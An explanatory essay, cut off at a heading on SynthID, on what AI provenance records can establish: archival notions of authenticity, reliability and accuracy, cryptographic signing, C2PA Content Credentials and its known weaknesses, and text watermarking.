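# What Provenance Records Can and Cannot Establish About AI Training Data and Outputs

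## What do archivists mean by an authentic, reliable and accurate record?

A provenance record describes where something came from and what people did to it afterwards. Museums keep them for paintings, and courts require them for blood samples. For AI, provenance records include the descriptions that companies write of their models' training text and images, the signed labels they attach to generated pictures, the statistical signals they hide in generated text, and the logs they keep of what a model did. Researchers have also proposed ways for a developer to prove to an outsider that a particular dataset and training run produced a particular model.

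People use these records for different purposes. A newspaper editor wants to know whether a photograph came from a camera. A hospital wants to know whether a medical model learned from doctors or from an internet forum, and a regulator may want to know whether the model is safe to use. All three depend on how far someone can trust a document about events they did not witness, a question archivists have long worked on. Archivists distinguish three properties. A record is authentic if it is the document it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it. It is reliable if it can stand for the facts it is about, because its form is complete and somebody controlled how it was made. It is accurate if its content is correct. In ordinary speech, people use the three words interchangeably, which makes it easy to mistake proof that a record is authentic for proof that its content is true.

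### Records, provenance and custody

InterPARES's *Intellectual Framework* (2008) defines a record as a document that someone makes or receives in the course of a practical activity, as an instrument or by-product of that activity, and sets aside for action or reference. (InterPARES is a series of international research projects on preserving digital records, which began in 1999.) A record's value as evidence comes from its tie to the activity. An invoice is good evidence of a sale because the seller wrote it to get paid. A company's blog post describing its training data is also a record, but the activity that produced it is publicity.

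A record also needs a fixed form and stable content. Luciana Duranti (2007), who directed the first InterPARES project, reported in *The InterPARES 2 Project (2002–2007)* that the first project found most systems that should have contained records did not, because their entries kept changing. A training dataset that engineers overwrite in place has the same problem. Unless somebody saved a fixed copy, nobody can later examine the data the model learned from.

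Under the rule of provenance, as the Society of American Archivists describes it, archivists keep records from different sources apart and keep each source's records in their creators' order. For AI, provenance has a wider sense, the origin and history of a dataset, a model or an output. Chain of custody is narrower. The Society's *chain of custody* entry defines it as the succession of offices or persons who have held the materials since their creation, and lawyers use the same phrase for evidence on its way to court. A useful chain for a dataset would list the vendor who collected it, the contractor who cleaned it and the team that trained on it, and describe what each did to the files.

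The English archival theorist Hilary Jenkinson thought archives were almost certainly authentic if they had passed in unbroken custody from the office that created them to its successor or to a responsible archivist. Later archivists have objected that archives are partial and political from the start. That objection is about what goes into archives, so it doesn't contradict Jenkinson's claim about what happens to them afterwards.

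### How a record becomes reliable

Duranti's short 1995 article *Reliability and Authenticity* argues for keeping the two concepts separate. It opens with two early medieval ways of making people keep their word. In the Roman way, a notary or public officer wrote the obligation down, the parties signed, and the writer countersigned. In the Frankish way, the parties spoke the obligation aloud before witnesses and let an object, such as a piece of wood, represent it. If they later needed proof, they or their descendants recounted the matter to a royal judge, who put it in writing and sealed it. In both cases, the obligation's credibility came from the notary or judge, and personal seals and secure storage would only have protected the document from tampering.

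In this argument, a record is reliable when its user can treat it as the fact it is evidence of. For example, an official who sees a reliable certificate of citizenship treats the holder as a citizen without checking birth registers. Only two things make a record reliable. The first is completeness of form, which means the record has every element that the surrounding legal and social system requires, most commonly a date and a signature. The date fixes the relation between the author and the act, and the signature makes someone answerable for the content. The second is control over how the record is created, through rules on who may sign what, who else must report the same fact, where the record goes next and how the office files it. Stricter rules and a more settled routine make the record more reliable.

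Duranti accepts that an original is usually more reliable than a copy, but attributes this to the original's greater completeness and the stricter procedure behind it, not to what happens to a record on its way to the reader. A copy made under a stricter procedure than the original is the more reliable of the two. In Roman municipalities, officials transcribed private agreements into public registers, the *gesta municipalia*, and this public procedure could make the transcripts more reliable than the agreements themselves. Two originals can also differ in reliability. Readers can act on a memo that a manager signs and sends through the records office, but they ought to verify the same memo if the manager emails it straight to an employee, with no copy to the files and no request for acknowledgement. The two memos also carry different weight in legal proceedings.

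Proof of authenticity establishes that nobody manipulated, substituted or falsified a record after its makers completed it. It cannot add reliability that the record lacked at that moment. Certifying a copy of a doubtful document, for example, does not make its contents more reliable. Duranti applies this to an email whose form nobody prescribed and whose writing nobody controlled. An electronic seal and a time stamp make the email an authentic record, but it still cannot be treated as the fact it stands for.

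People confuse reliability and authenticity partly because some features of a record serve both. Signatures, seals and attestations complete a record's form, which serves reliability, and are hard to forge, which serves authenticity. Duranti thought that the makers of early electronic systems had attended to authenticity and neglected reliability, buying seals and time stamps while their staff produced "the sloppiest records creation ever in the history of record making". That line is a polemic from the mid-1990s, and the article offers no data for it, but the argument does not depend on it.

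According to the same article, a later user needs to know that somebody made the record under controlled circumstances in the regular flow of work, reasonably soon after the facts. The user also needs to know that this person was competent to make it and had a duty or a direct interest in getting it right. Evidence law had adopted similar criteria by the end of the nineteenth century. A passage by the archival scholar Heather MacNeil, reprinted in InterPARES Trust's *authenticity* entry, describes how the common law gave credence to records that businesses made in the ordinary course of their affairs. The condition about interest is the awkward one for AI, because a developer is competent to describe its own training data but may have a stronger interest in a flattering description than in a correct one.

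### Where accuracy comes in

Duranti's closest term for truth in the 1995 article is "genuineness", which has no test of its own. In her account, literate societies presume that a record's content is true if the record is both reliable and authentic. This presumption is sensible for office work, but it is false for some records. Anne Gilliland-Swetland (2002), in *Testing Our Truths*, made the related point that records in an archive can be authentic, in the sense that they are the ones the archive received and nobody has secretly altered them since, with no guarantee that they were accurate or complete when they arrived.

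The second InterPARES project, which began in 2002, studied accuracy separately from reliability and authenticity. The project had moved beyond office paperwork to digital art, scientific data and online government services. Its research plan, InterPARES's *The Concepts of Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity*, includes the questions of what accuracy means in each field and what controls would justify presuming it. Accuracy needs its own term because a record can be properly made and still be wrong. For example, a laboratory can log temperature readings on the correct form, at the correct hour and with the correct signature, but the readings will be wrong if the thermometer reads two degrees high. Under the archival definition in InterPARES Trust's *accuracy* entry, only analysis of the content can establish accuracy. In this case, somebody would have to check both the readings and the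 thermometer.

The definitions that came out of this work, as InterPARES gave them in 2008, are these:

| Term | Definition | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The trustworthiness of a record as a statement of fact | The completeness of its form and the control over its making |
| Accuracy | How far the content is precise, correct, truthful, undistorted and to the point | The content itself |
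| Authenticity | The trustworthiness of a record as a record: it is what it purports to be, without tampering or corruption | Its identity, and its integrity since its making |
| Authentication | A declaration of authenticity, at one point in time, by a person entitled to make it | The declaration and the standing of the person who made it |

A policy framework that Duranti and two colleagues wrote for the second InterPARES project, and that InterPARES Trust quotes, makes whoever makes the record solely responsible for its reliability. A later custodian can protect or ruin a reliable record, but cannot make an unreliable one reliable.

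Other fields define these terms differently. According to *The logic of archival authenticity*, ISO 15489, the international standard on records management, counts a record as reliable when what it states is accurate, so a reliable record cannot be wrong. It is also unclear how far people outside the profession share the archival vocabulary. The Society of American Archivists' *International Research on Permanent Authentic Records in Electronic Systems* entry quotes a remark that little research has examined whether the people who make and use records understand reliability and authenticity in the same way. The InterPARES terms are still better for AI provenance, because they allow for a record that is false even though careful people made it by a sound procedure.

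### Hashes, signatures, certificates and timestamps

Most digital provenance systems use a few cryptographic tools. These systems include Content Credentials, the signed origin records that some cameras and editing programs attach to images.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The function is designed to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash. If a vendor publishes the hash of a dataset and a customer computes the same hash from a downloaded copy, the customer has the same file the vendor had. The hash carries no information about who made the file or when.

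A *digital signature* connects a document to a signer, who holds two linked keys, one private and one public. Software computes the document's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits both that key and that exact document. A successful check shows that a holder of the private key approved exactly this data, but not that they were the rightful holder, since a thief with a stolen key can produce valid signatures.

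A public key is a long number, and a *certificate* connects it to a name. An organisation called a certificate authority checks who controls the key and then signs a statement that the key belongs to, for example, a particular company. The certificate is therefore a record itself, and its reliability depends on the checks the authority made before issuing it.

To get a *trusted timestamp*, the owner of a file sends its hash to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. This shows that the file existed by that time, but not when it was first written or when the events it describes took place.

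All four tools support authenticity. The hash supports integrity, the signature and certificate support both integrity and identity, and the timestamp fixes a date after which any change to the file can be detected. The tools add a little to reliability, but only under certain conditions. A date and a signature are elements of a record's form, so they help to complete the record when a procedure requires a competent person to supply them. A timestamp can also help show that a record was made promptly. If other evidence shows that an event happened at noon and the report's timestamp reads 12:05, the author wrote the report within five minutes of the event. Without a procedure that requires these elements, the document is in the same position as Duranti's sealed email. The tools add nothing to accuracy, because they work the same way whether the document's content is true or false.

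Duranti (2004), in *Definition of Electronic Records in the Public Sector*, compared digital signatures to wax seals. Both let a reader verify where a record came from and that it is intact, and both stop the signer from disowning it later. The paper also notes two differences. A digital signature is tied to one person and one document, whereas a seal was tied only to a person and could go on any document. A digital signature is also only a mathematical expression and doesn't express authority as a seal did, so any authority behind it has to come from somewhere else, such as the office the signer holds.

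### Why one successful check does not last

Archivists use "authentication" differently from people in computing, for whom it usually means establishing who is logging in. InterPARES Trust's *authentication* entry defines it as a declaration of a record's authenticity at a specific point in time by somebody with the authority to make it. Authenticity is a property that a record has to keep for as long as it exists, and *The Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* (Duranti, 2001) states that authentication does not establish it over time.

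A signature check on Friday doesn't cover later changes, and someone can swap the file on Saturday. Certificates expire and private keys leak. Hash functions also become less secure over time. SHA-1, once standard, no longer protects against forgery because researchers learned to construct different files that share a hash.

Keepers of digital records have to change them because software and file formats become obsolete. Duranti concluded that nobody can preserve an electronic record, only the ability to reproduce it. InterPARES therefore defined a record as intact if its identity is clear and the message it is meant to convey is unaltered, even if the underlying bits have changed. A hash check, by contrast, fails if a single bit changes. An archivist who converts an old word-processor file into a current format and documents the conversion has kept an authentic record but invalidated every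 signature on it. A developer who re-compresses a dataset to save space does the same. The 2001 paper reports that digital authentication measures had hampered long-term preservation in practice. The 2004 paper adds that signatures help when records are sent from one place to another but usually make them harder to maintain.

This finding is about archives, which keep records for decades. A hash and a signature work very well for a dataset that moves from a vendor to a developer in one week. The archivists' concern starts to matter when a court or an accident investigator asks, six years later, for the data behind a model that people are still using.

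Records stay authentic over such a stretch mostly through procedure. Duranti lists eight requirements for the organisation that created the records. It should attach to each record the names, dates and subject that identify it, restrict who can alter or delete records and log every access, guard against loss, plan for changes of technology, and designate one official copy where many exist. The other three requirements cover the prescribed forms of documents, the rules for authenticating them, and the documentation that travels with records when they leave the system. The more of these requirements an organisation meets, the stronger the presumption that its records are authentic. If the presumption is too weak, someone has to verify the records individually, for example by comparing them with backup tapes or with copies that other people hold.

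InterPARES requires a trusted custodian of records to be a neutral third party with no stake in their content and no reason to alter them. An AI company that stores its own training logs does not meet that condition, even if its engineers and backups are excellent.

### A signed manifest of medical answers

Suppose a data vendor sells an AI developer a file of 10,000 answers to medical questions. The vendor includes a manifest, a short document that gives the dataset's name, the data file's hash, the date, and a statement that licensed doctors wrote all the answers. The vendor has digitally signed the manifest and obtained a trusted timestamp for it.

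The developer computes the hash of the data file and finds that it matches the one in the manifest. The signature matches the vendor's public key, a certificate authority vouches that the key is the vendor's, and the timestamp is valid. Unless the key was stolen or the certificate authority was careless, the developer now knows that the manifest is authentic, meaning that the vendor signed it for this file no later than the date in the timestamp and that nobody has changed the manifest or the file since.

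Now suppose that a sales manager filled in the manifest the night before delivery. The people who wrote the answers had ticked a box marked "I am a licensed physician" when they signed up, and nobody checked their licences. The manifest has no licence numbers, issuing authorities or dates of writing. By Duranti's criteria, its form is incomplete and its creation was uncontrolled, and the manager was in no position to attest to anyone's licence and wanted to complete the sale. The developer therefore cannot treat the claim that doctors wrote the answers as fact. A longer signing key would not help, and neither would a notary, who could attest only that the manager signed. The signature is still strong evidence that the vendor made this claim on this date, which the developer's lawyers could use if the claim proves false.

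The vendor could do much better. InterPARES's *What Is a Reliable Record in the Traditional Environment?* lists several ways to make an author trustworthy: let only certain people produce the record, require signatures, have each author report only a portion of the fact, have several authors report the same fact, and make one record serve different purposes and users. A credentials officer could look up each writer with the medical licensing board and record the licence number and search date. Writers would work under individual accounts, and the system would log each answer when it was submitted. The accounts department would pay the writers from the same log, so an error would cost somebody money, and a second officer would reconcile the totals and countersign the manifest. A developer could reasonably act on a manifest from that process without repeating the work.

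The manifest could still be wrong. Suppose 250 doctors took part, and twelve of them, short of time, each pasted in 40 answers from a chatbot. The procedure recorded that a licensed account holder submitted each answer, but not who or what wrote it. The statement in the manifest is therefore false for 480 of the 10,000 answers, even though every signature verifies and every officer followed the rules.

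Discovering this takes evidence from outside the record. An inspector might interview the doctors, or compare the suspect answers with ones the same people wrote under observation. Sampling makes the work manageable. With 4.8 per cent of the answers affected, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.952⁶⁰) of containing at least one of them, though the inspector must still recognise it as a chatbot's answer, which is harder.

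A record can also be reliable but fail a test of authenticity. If the vendor re-compressed the data file after signing, the hash no longer matches and the shipment fails the first check, although doctors may have written every word. InterPARES's *What Is an Authentic Record in the Traditional Environment?* allows that experts, or witnesses to a record's making, can still prove that a record which fails the test is genuine, but the user has no right to assume it is.

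Even when a manifest is authentic, reliable and accurate, its accuracy extends only to what it covers, which here is who wrote the answers. Licensed doctors make mistakes and disagree, and some have out-of-date knowledge. A developer who wants to know whether the drug doses in the answers are correct has to have someone check the doses.

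## What do signed credentials on images and video prove?

Content Credentials do for images, video and audio what the data vendor's signed manifest did for a dataset. Their specifications come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA drew on two earlier projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and the BBC and Microsoft's Project Origin. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to support the standard in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Google's Pixel phones, Adobe's Creative Cloud programs and some AI image generators now attach credentials too. The British government is trialling them on some of its own content, according to Government Communications' notice *Content Credentials* (October 2026).

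### From the camera to the picture desk

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, crops it on a laptop and sends it to a newspaper.

When the shutter closes, the camera writes a set of *assertions*, which may include the camera model, the date, the location, and a statement that a camera captured the image. The camera then puts the assertions and a hash of the image in a manifest and signs the manifest. The hash ties the manifest to this one image. If someone paints a car out of the image, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and altering the manifest to hide the edit invalidates the signature.

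The editing program then writes a new manifest that lists the crop and keeps the camera's version, with its own history, as an "ingredient". It signs this manifest with its own key. The signers are the camera and the editing program, and the photographer's name need not appear anywhere. C2PA no longer defines how a credential should express identity, so a name in a credential is only as reliable as the identity system the credential's creator chose. Either signer can also get a trusted timestamp, but the standard doesn't require one.

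Anybody can make a pair of keys and a certificate with Nikon's name on it. Validators, the programs that check credentials, therefore look for the signer's certificate on a *trust list*. C2PA maintains an official list through its conformance programme, which began in 2025 and certifies signing products, validators and certificate authorities.

A picture editor at the newspaper opens the file in a validator. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification requires the validator to find the most recent manifest and then check, in order, the signature, the timestamp, the certificate's revocation status, the assertions, the ingredients and the image against its hash. If every step succeeds, the editor knows that a listed camera and a listed program signed these manifests and that nobody has changed the protected parts of the picture since.

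In the archivists' terms, that makes the credential authentic. Its reliability depends on how well the camera controls what it signs. The standard's backers do not claim that signing also establishes its accuracy. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true". Even if every assertion in the credential is correct, the caption sent to the newspaper with the picture may name the wrong town.

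### The April 2026 security analysis

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues describe their paper, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. They examined the specifications, a selection of validators and the conformance programme. They also used formal methods, modelling the core protocols mathematically to look for cases where the signer and the validator end up with different values for the same thing, such as the time of signing.

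They use "authenticity" to mean that a picture truthfully represents real events, as many people in this field do, and they say that C2PA offers no proof of it. C2PA does try to offer evidence of authenticity by the archivists' narrower definition, and most of the study is about how well it succeeds.

By the team's count, the specifications make only two security claims. The team added three goals that it thinks any provenance system needs.

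| Goal | Who set it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA | Validators detect tampering with the credential |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Validators detect changes to the protected parts of the file |
| Timestamp agreement | The study | Signer and validator agree on the timestamp |
| Validator consistency | The study | Validators using the same specification version and trust lists reach the same verdict |
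| Strong file integrity | The study | Validators detect a change to any part of the file |

They concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five. They regard the underlying cryptography as well tested, and the hash will still fail to match if a stranger retouches an ordinary signed photograph. But they object that nobody can rely on a validator's approval when someone is trying to cheat.

The finding about revoked certificates is the most serious because it undermines all five goals. When a thief steals a signing key, or a manufacturer discovers a fault in its cameras, the certificate authority should revoke the certificate to show that it no longer vouches for the key. This only helps if validators check for revocations, and C2PA makes the check optional for privacy reasons. The only method C2PA permits is to query the authority about one certificate at a time, which reveals which certificate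 someone is looking at. C2PA forbids the other common method, a downloadable list of all revoked certificates, although the team argues that the list would reveal much less.

Someone can also replace the timestamp without detection, because it covers the image's signature but nothing in the signed data refers to it. Researchers replaced the timestamp on a test image, and validators displayed the new date with no warning that it might not be the original. An accurate timestamping service could only supply a later date, but a reader who takes that date for the time of capture could think a photo of last year's flood was taken this morning.

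C2PA lets a signer leave parts of a file unprotected by excluding them from the hash, so that a photographer can later remove sensitive details such as a location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS coordinates in this unprotected part. The team changed the coordinates in a Pixel photograph, and a conforming validator, ProofMode Verify, accepted the file and displayed the false location. This is a serious problem for picture editors, because the location of a photograph is often in dispute. The team suggests using additional signatures to handle the removal of sensitive details.

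The validators also disagreed about whether to accept the same image, and users could get conflicting answers about whether AI had generated it. The team blames overly liberal policies, missing information such as version numbers, and a certification process that doesn't include source code review.

Finally, a credential can fail validation once its signing certificate expires. Archivists warned about this kind of failure in 2001. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA pilot passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential may fail while the record must still be kept. A trusted timestamp can help by showing that the file was signed while the certificate was valid, but not every signer gets one.

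It is hard to say how much of this will last. Golaszewski and colleagues analysed version 2.2 of the C2PA specifications in detail, along with version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They found that the programme certified products without technical review. Version 2.3 of the specifications, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes they suggested. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

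Most of the proposed remedies are ordinary engineering: mandatory revocation checks, timestamps that nobody can swap, protection for the whole file, and outside audits. If C2PA adopted them all, a validator's approval would be much better evidence that a credential is authentic, but the picture editor would still have to ask what the camera checked before it signed.

### The Nikon Z6 III

In August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let owners of its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Owners requested a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera. Nikon said the function supported "confirmation of image authenticity" and protected against falsified pictures.

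Eight days after the release, Nikon confirmed a fault. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack had got his camera to sign an image from a different, uncertified camera. Over the next few weeks, he also got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI's output, not a photograph of a screen.

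The signature on the pug image was genuine. A real Z6 III signed the file with a certificate that Nikon had issued, and the signature matched the file. Horshack had not stolen a key or broken any cryptography. People would take the camera's signature to mean that the picture came from its own sensor, but the camera could also sign image data from elsewhere. In Duranti's terms, the record was authentic but unreliable because nobody had controlled its creation.

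Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. In its email, Nikon warned that credentials on pictures already taken "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Even a news photographer who had used the camera properly during those few days lost the credentials, presumably because a signature from a faulty camera looks the same whatever it signed.

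The remedy also depended on camera owners and on the people who make and use validators. The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud. The available validators did not check for revoked certificates unless a user told them to. When Horshack turned the check on, his forgeries failed it. He thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one open-source validator to turn the check on by default.

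Golaszewski and colleagues date Nikon's revocation of the certificate to November 2025. Months later, they retested an AI image that the camera had signed. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid and another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation.

### When the signer made the image itself

The best case for Content Credentials involves a different sort of signer, a company that generates an image and signs it online in a secure data centre. Young and colleagues considered this case when asking what makes a validation result deserve high confidence. The company also hides a watermark in the image, with an ID number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. It stores a *soft hash* as well, which is a fingerprint that stays the same after minor edits.

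They then listed what a validator might find later, allowing for attacks and errors. The manifest could match the image, not match it, or be missing, and the watermark and soft hash each had several possible states. Of the 60 combinations, 20 gave high confidence. In 16 of those, the attached manifest is valid and matches the image, so the other checks don't matter. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the image. A soft hash alone never gave high confidence, because two different pictures can share one.

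The 20 out of 60 is a count of rows in a table, not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect that, until the standard is more widespread, a validator will be able to establish nothing about most files.

High confidence here again refers to authenticity, meaning that the image is the one the company signed and its assertions are unchanged. But where Microsoft both generates and signs an image online, the authors also affirm that the assertions are accurate. They are Microsoft employees vouching for Microsoft's procedures, which is a reason for some caution, but their reasoning is good. The company's own system made the image and automatically recorded at the time that AI had made it, which meets most of the conditions that evidence law sets for trusting a business record. The company also has no obvious motive for passing off a photograph as AI output.

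A signed credential in which a company states that its own system generated an image or video is about as strong as these records get. Its usefulness is limited because the people who most want to deceive can use open-source models, whose output need not carry any credential.

### Signing on somebody else's device

The claim "a camera captured this" is harder to support, because the person whose honesty is in question controls the camera.

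The owner of a PC can usually act as its administrator and replace the program that writes the manifests. Hardware can stop the signing key from leaving the machine, but Young and colleagues say it does little to stop the wrong program from using the key. They conclude that high confidence isn't feasible when a conventional offline camera or recorder adds the credential. Devices would need *secure enclaves*, sealed-off areas of hardware that the owner's other software cannot interfere with. They consider phones an easier problem because Android and iOS can detect when an owner has removed the system's restrictions and can certify that the signing app is running unmodified.

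Version 2.3 of the specifications lets a certificate reflect how secure the signing environment is. A validator can then tell whether a well-protected phone or a less secure device signed a photograph. This is a sensible response to the Nikon problem because it records some information about reliability. When Young and colleagues wrote, no guidance yet existed on how to show these security levels to viewers.

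The highest security rating that the conformance programme currently defines has already failed once to prevent a forgery. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds that rating. Buchanan also posted a video that YouTube labelled "captured with a camera", though Google seems to have removed the label later the same day. The rating describes how a product should behave, and it can't guarantee that nobody has tampered with a particular phone.

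Apple has tried to solve the problem by signing earlier, in an opt-in camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro called Reference Image. Apple (2026) objects that C2PA-based systems attach provenance after capture, so a failure anywhere in the editing chain can corrupt the record in a way the viewer can't detect. Sam Gregory, who has spent more than a decade on trusted camera tools at the human rights group WITNESS and worked on C2PA's harms assessment, described how Reference Image works after a briefing from Apple.

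Each camera sensor generates its own key in the factory and never releases the private half. When a photographer uses the mode, the sensor signs its raw data and the earliest time the picture could have been taken, before any software can process the data. The phone's security chip signs the metadata, and a timestamp added shortly afterwards sets the latest possible time. If the photographer wants a viewable copy, Apple's servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and phone belong together, process the image as little as possible and add Apple's signature. This signature is the same on every reference image, so it doesn't identify the photographer. Apple also uses a private AI model to score how closely the raw data resembles its sensors' output, and it can revoke every image from a sensor whose pictures drift too far from what is expected.

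In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) describes the feature as the most reliable way yet to ensure that a photograph shows reality. It targets the kind of gap that let the pug image through, because the sensor signs only its own readings.

A photograph of an AI-generated picture on a good monitor still fits Apple's promise of "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera". Gregory notes that Apple doesn't specify in its white paper whether its fraud checks look for pictures of screens, a common trick that specialist camera apps have guarded against for some time. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* does check that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject, but as of December 2026 it covers still images and not video.

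A depth check can detect a photographed screen, but not staging with actors, props or a flooded film set, because these are three-dimensional. With a perfect sensor and a phone that hasn't been tampered with, the picture editor would know that light from some real scene entered this camera between two known times. That helps a lot in many disputes, and may be enough to settle whether a photograph is AI-generated. Someone would still have to investigate who flooded the street, or whether the people in the picture are who the caption says they are.

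### Credentials that go missing

All of this assumes that credentials reach the viewer, and many don't. C2PA states that its design doesn't protect against the complete removal of manifests. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them, so a credential can be lost unintentionally. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) rightly concludes that a missing credential leaves a picture's origin unresolved. A picture without one might come from an old camera, a new camera with the function switched off, a website that discarded the credential, or an image generator.

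A watermark can help reconnect a picture with its lost manifest. If the watermark and the manifest disagree, a reviewer has a concrete reason to investigate.

What viewers see also depends on the platform. Young and colleagues made an image with Microsoft Designer and shared it, with its credentials attached, on five social media sites. LinkedIn displayed the Content Credentials icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the user chose to declare that the image was AI-generated. One image can't establish how these sites usually treat credentials, and the screenshots don't show whether those four sites discarded the credential or just didn't display it. Still, a label that depends on the uploader's declaration offers little protection against an uploader who wants to deceive.

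Messaging apps have also begun to show credentials. Since September 2026, Android users of Google Messages have been able to press and hold a supported photo, video or audio file and tap "Info" to see how it was made. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) points out that the feature doesn't tell users whether a file is real or fake, and shows nothing for files without credentials. It also helps only users who are already suspicious enough to check.

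From January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act will require large online platforms to detect provenance data that meets widely adopted specifications, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders sold in the state must offer users the option of adding such data. Young and colleagues warn that the wording could cover older kinds of metadata that are unsigned and that anyone can edit. Platforms that displayed this metadata would give forgers another way to mislead users. For example, a forger could make a picture of a current event look old by changing the date in ordinary photo metadata.

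### Real pictures that look fake, and the reverse

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attacks for deceptions that make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic.

The first kind requires no forgery. Suppose the photograph of the flooded street embarrasses a city government. Someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a corner of the picture, and the tool attaches a credential recording that AI modified part of it. The credential is authentic, reliable and accurate. But if a website shortens it to "AI-generated", or to a small icon that people read that way, the city can use the label as an excuse to dismiss the photograph.

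One proposed defence is for validators to show which region of the picture changed, next to a thumbnail of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit mattered. This seems right for people who open the validator, but those who scroll past the image in a feed see only a short label.

The opposite case is an AI-generated image with a credential asserting that a camera captured it, which Horshack's pug demonstrated harmlessly. An attacker could also use a stolen certificate. The defence then depends on a trust list that drops bad signers promptly and validators that apply the change, and Golaszewski and colleagues found the worst problems in these parts of the system. A cruder forger can skip the cryptography and paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture, but a viewer who clicks the icon can detect the forgery because nothing happens.

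To limit confusion, Young and colleagues recommend that public validators display only high-confidence results and that forensic investigators get access to the weaker signals. But the public tool would then withhold partial matches, which might be what a careful reader needs to trace a picture back to its source. Young and colleagues accept that some audiences, such as journalists and civil society groups, can make good use of uncertain results because they treat such results as one piece of evidence among several.

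The recommendation assumes that many people will take a valid credential as a sign that the content is true, however carefully the specification defines the credential. This is plausible. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material and public statements by C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers, and a service with "authenticity" in its name encourages the same misreading. But Young and colleagues did not test the assumption on viewers. They left detailed user studies to later work, and they call for research on how people respond to a mix of media with and without credentials.

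As credentials become common, people may become more sceptical of images and video without them. That would harm some important footage, such as a bystander's phone video of an atrocity, which may never have had a credential. To establish what the video shows, investigators would have to compare it with other footage, talk to witnesses and identify the place.

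## What does a watermark show about where an output came from?

A watermark is part of the picture or text itself. The company running the model slightly changes the pixels, or the way the model picks its words, to form a pattern that people don't notice but software can find with the right secret key. The pattern usually survives when someone takes a screenshot of a picture or copies and pastes a paragraph, whereas a screenshot can separate a picture from its credential. Plain text has few alternatives to watermarking because, as Young and colleagues point out, signed metadata needs a format such as a PDF or an Office document to hold it.

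A watermark usually holds much less information than a credential. A digital signature either matches or doesn't, whereas a watermark detector calculates how unlikely a pattern would be by chance, and somebody has to choose how unlikely it must be to count as a detection.

### Counting favoured words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes the scheme that is easiest to follow, although the large AI companies now use others. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each token, the watermarking software hashes the previous one and uses the result to divide the model's vocabulary at random into a favoured list and the rest. It then raises the scores of the favoured tokens by a fixed amount, and the model chooses as usual. Where several words would do, the extra score makes a favoured one more likely.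 After "Barack", the token "Obama" usually scores so far above the alternatives that the extra score makes no difference.

Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the list for each token in a finished passage and count how many tokens were favoured. They don't need the model. In text whose writer knew nothing of the rule, favoured tokens should turn up only as often as chance predicts. If a passage has T tokens, G of them favoured, and g is the share expected by chance, the test is:

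z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The top line is the surplus of favoured tokens. The bottom line is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies by luck. Suppose that a passage has 200 tokens, that a quarter of the vocabulary is favoured each time, and that 80 of the tokens turn out to be favoured. Chance predicts 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so z is 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. An unmarked passage would reach 80 about once in 450,000 attempts. (The bell curve that people normally use to interpret z gives once in two million, which is too optimistic this far from the average.)

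Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a passage as watermarked when its z-score exceeded 4, a threshold that wrongly flags about three in 100,000 unmarked passages. When the watermark favoured half the vocabulary, they detected 98.4 per cent of marked 200-token passages. Most of the passages they missed were predictable text, including some that the model had memorised from human writers and repeated almost word for word.

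These calculations treat each token as an independent draw. A human author who keeps repeating a phrase can break that assumption, because any word in it that happens to be favoured is favoured every time. Counting each repeated phrase only once fixes this.

### SynthID

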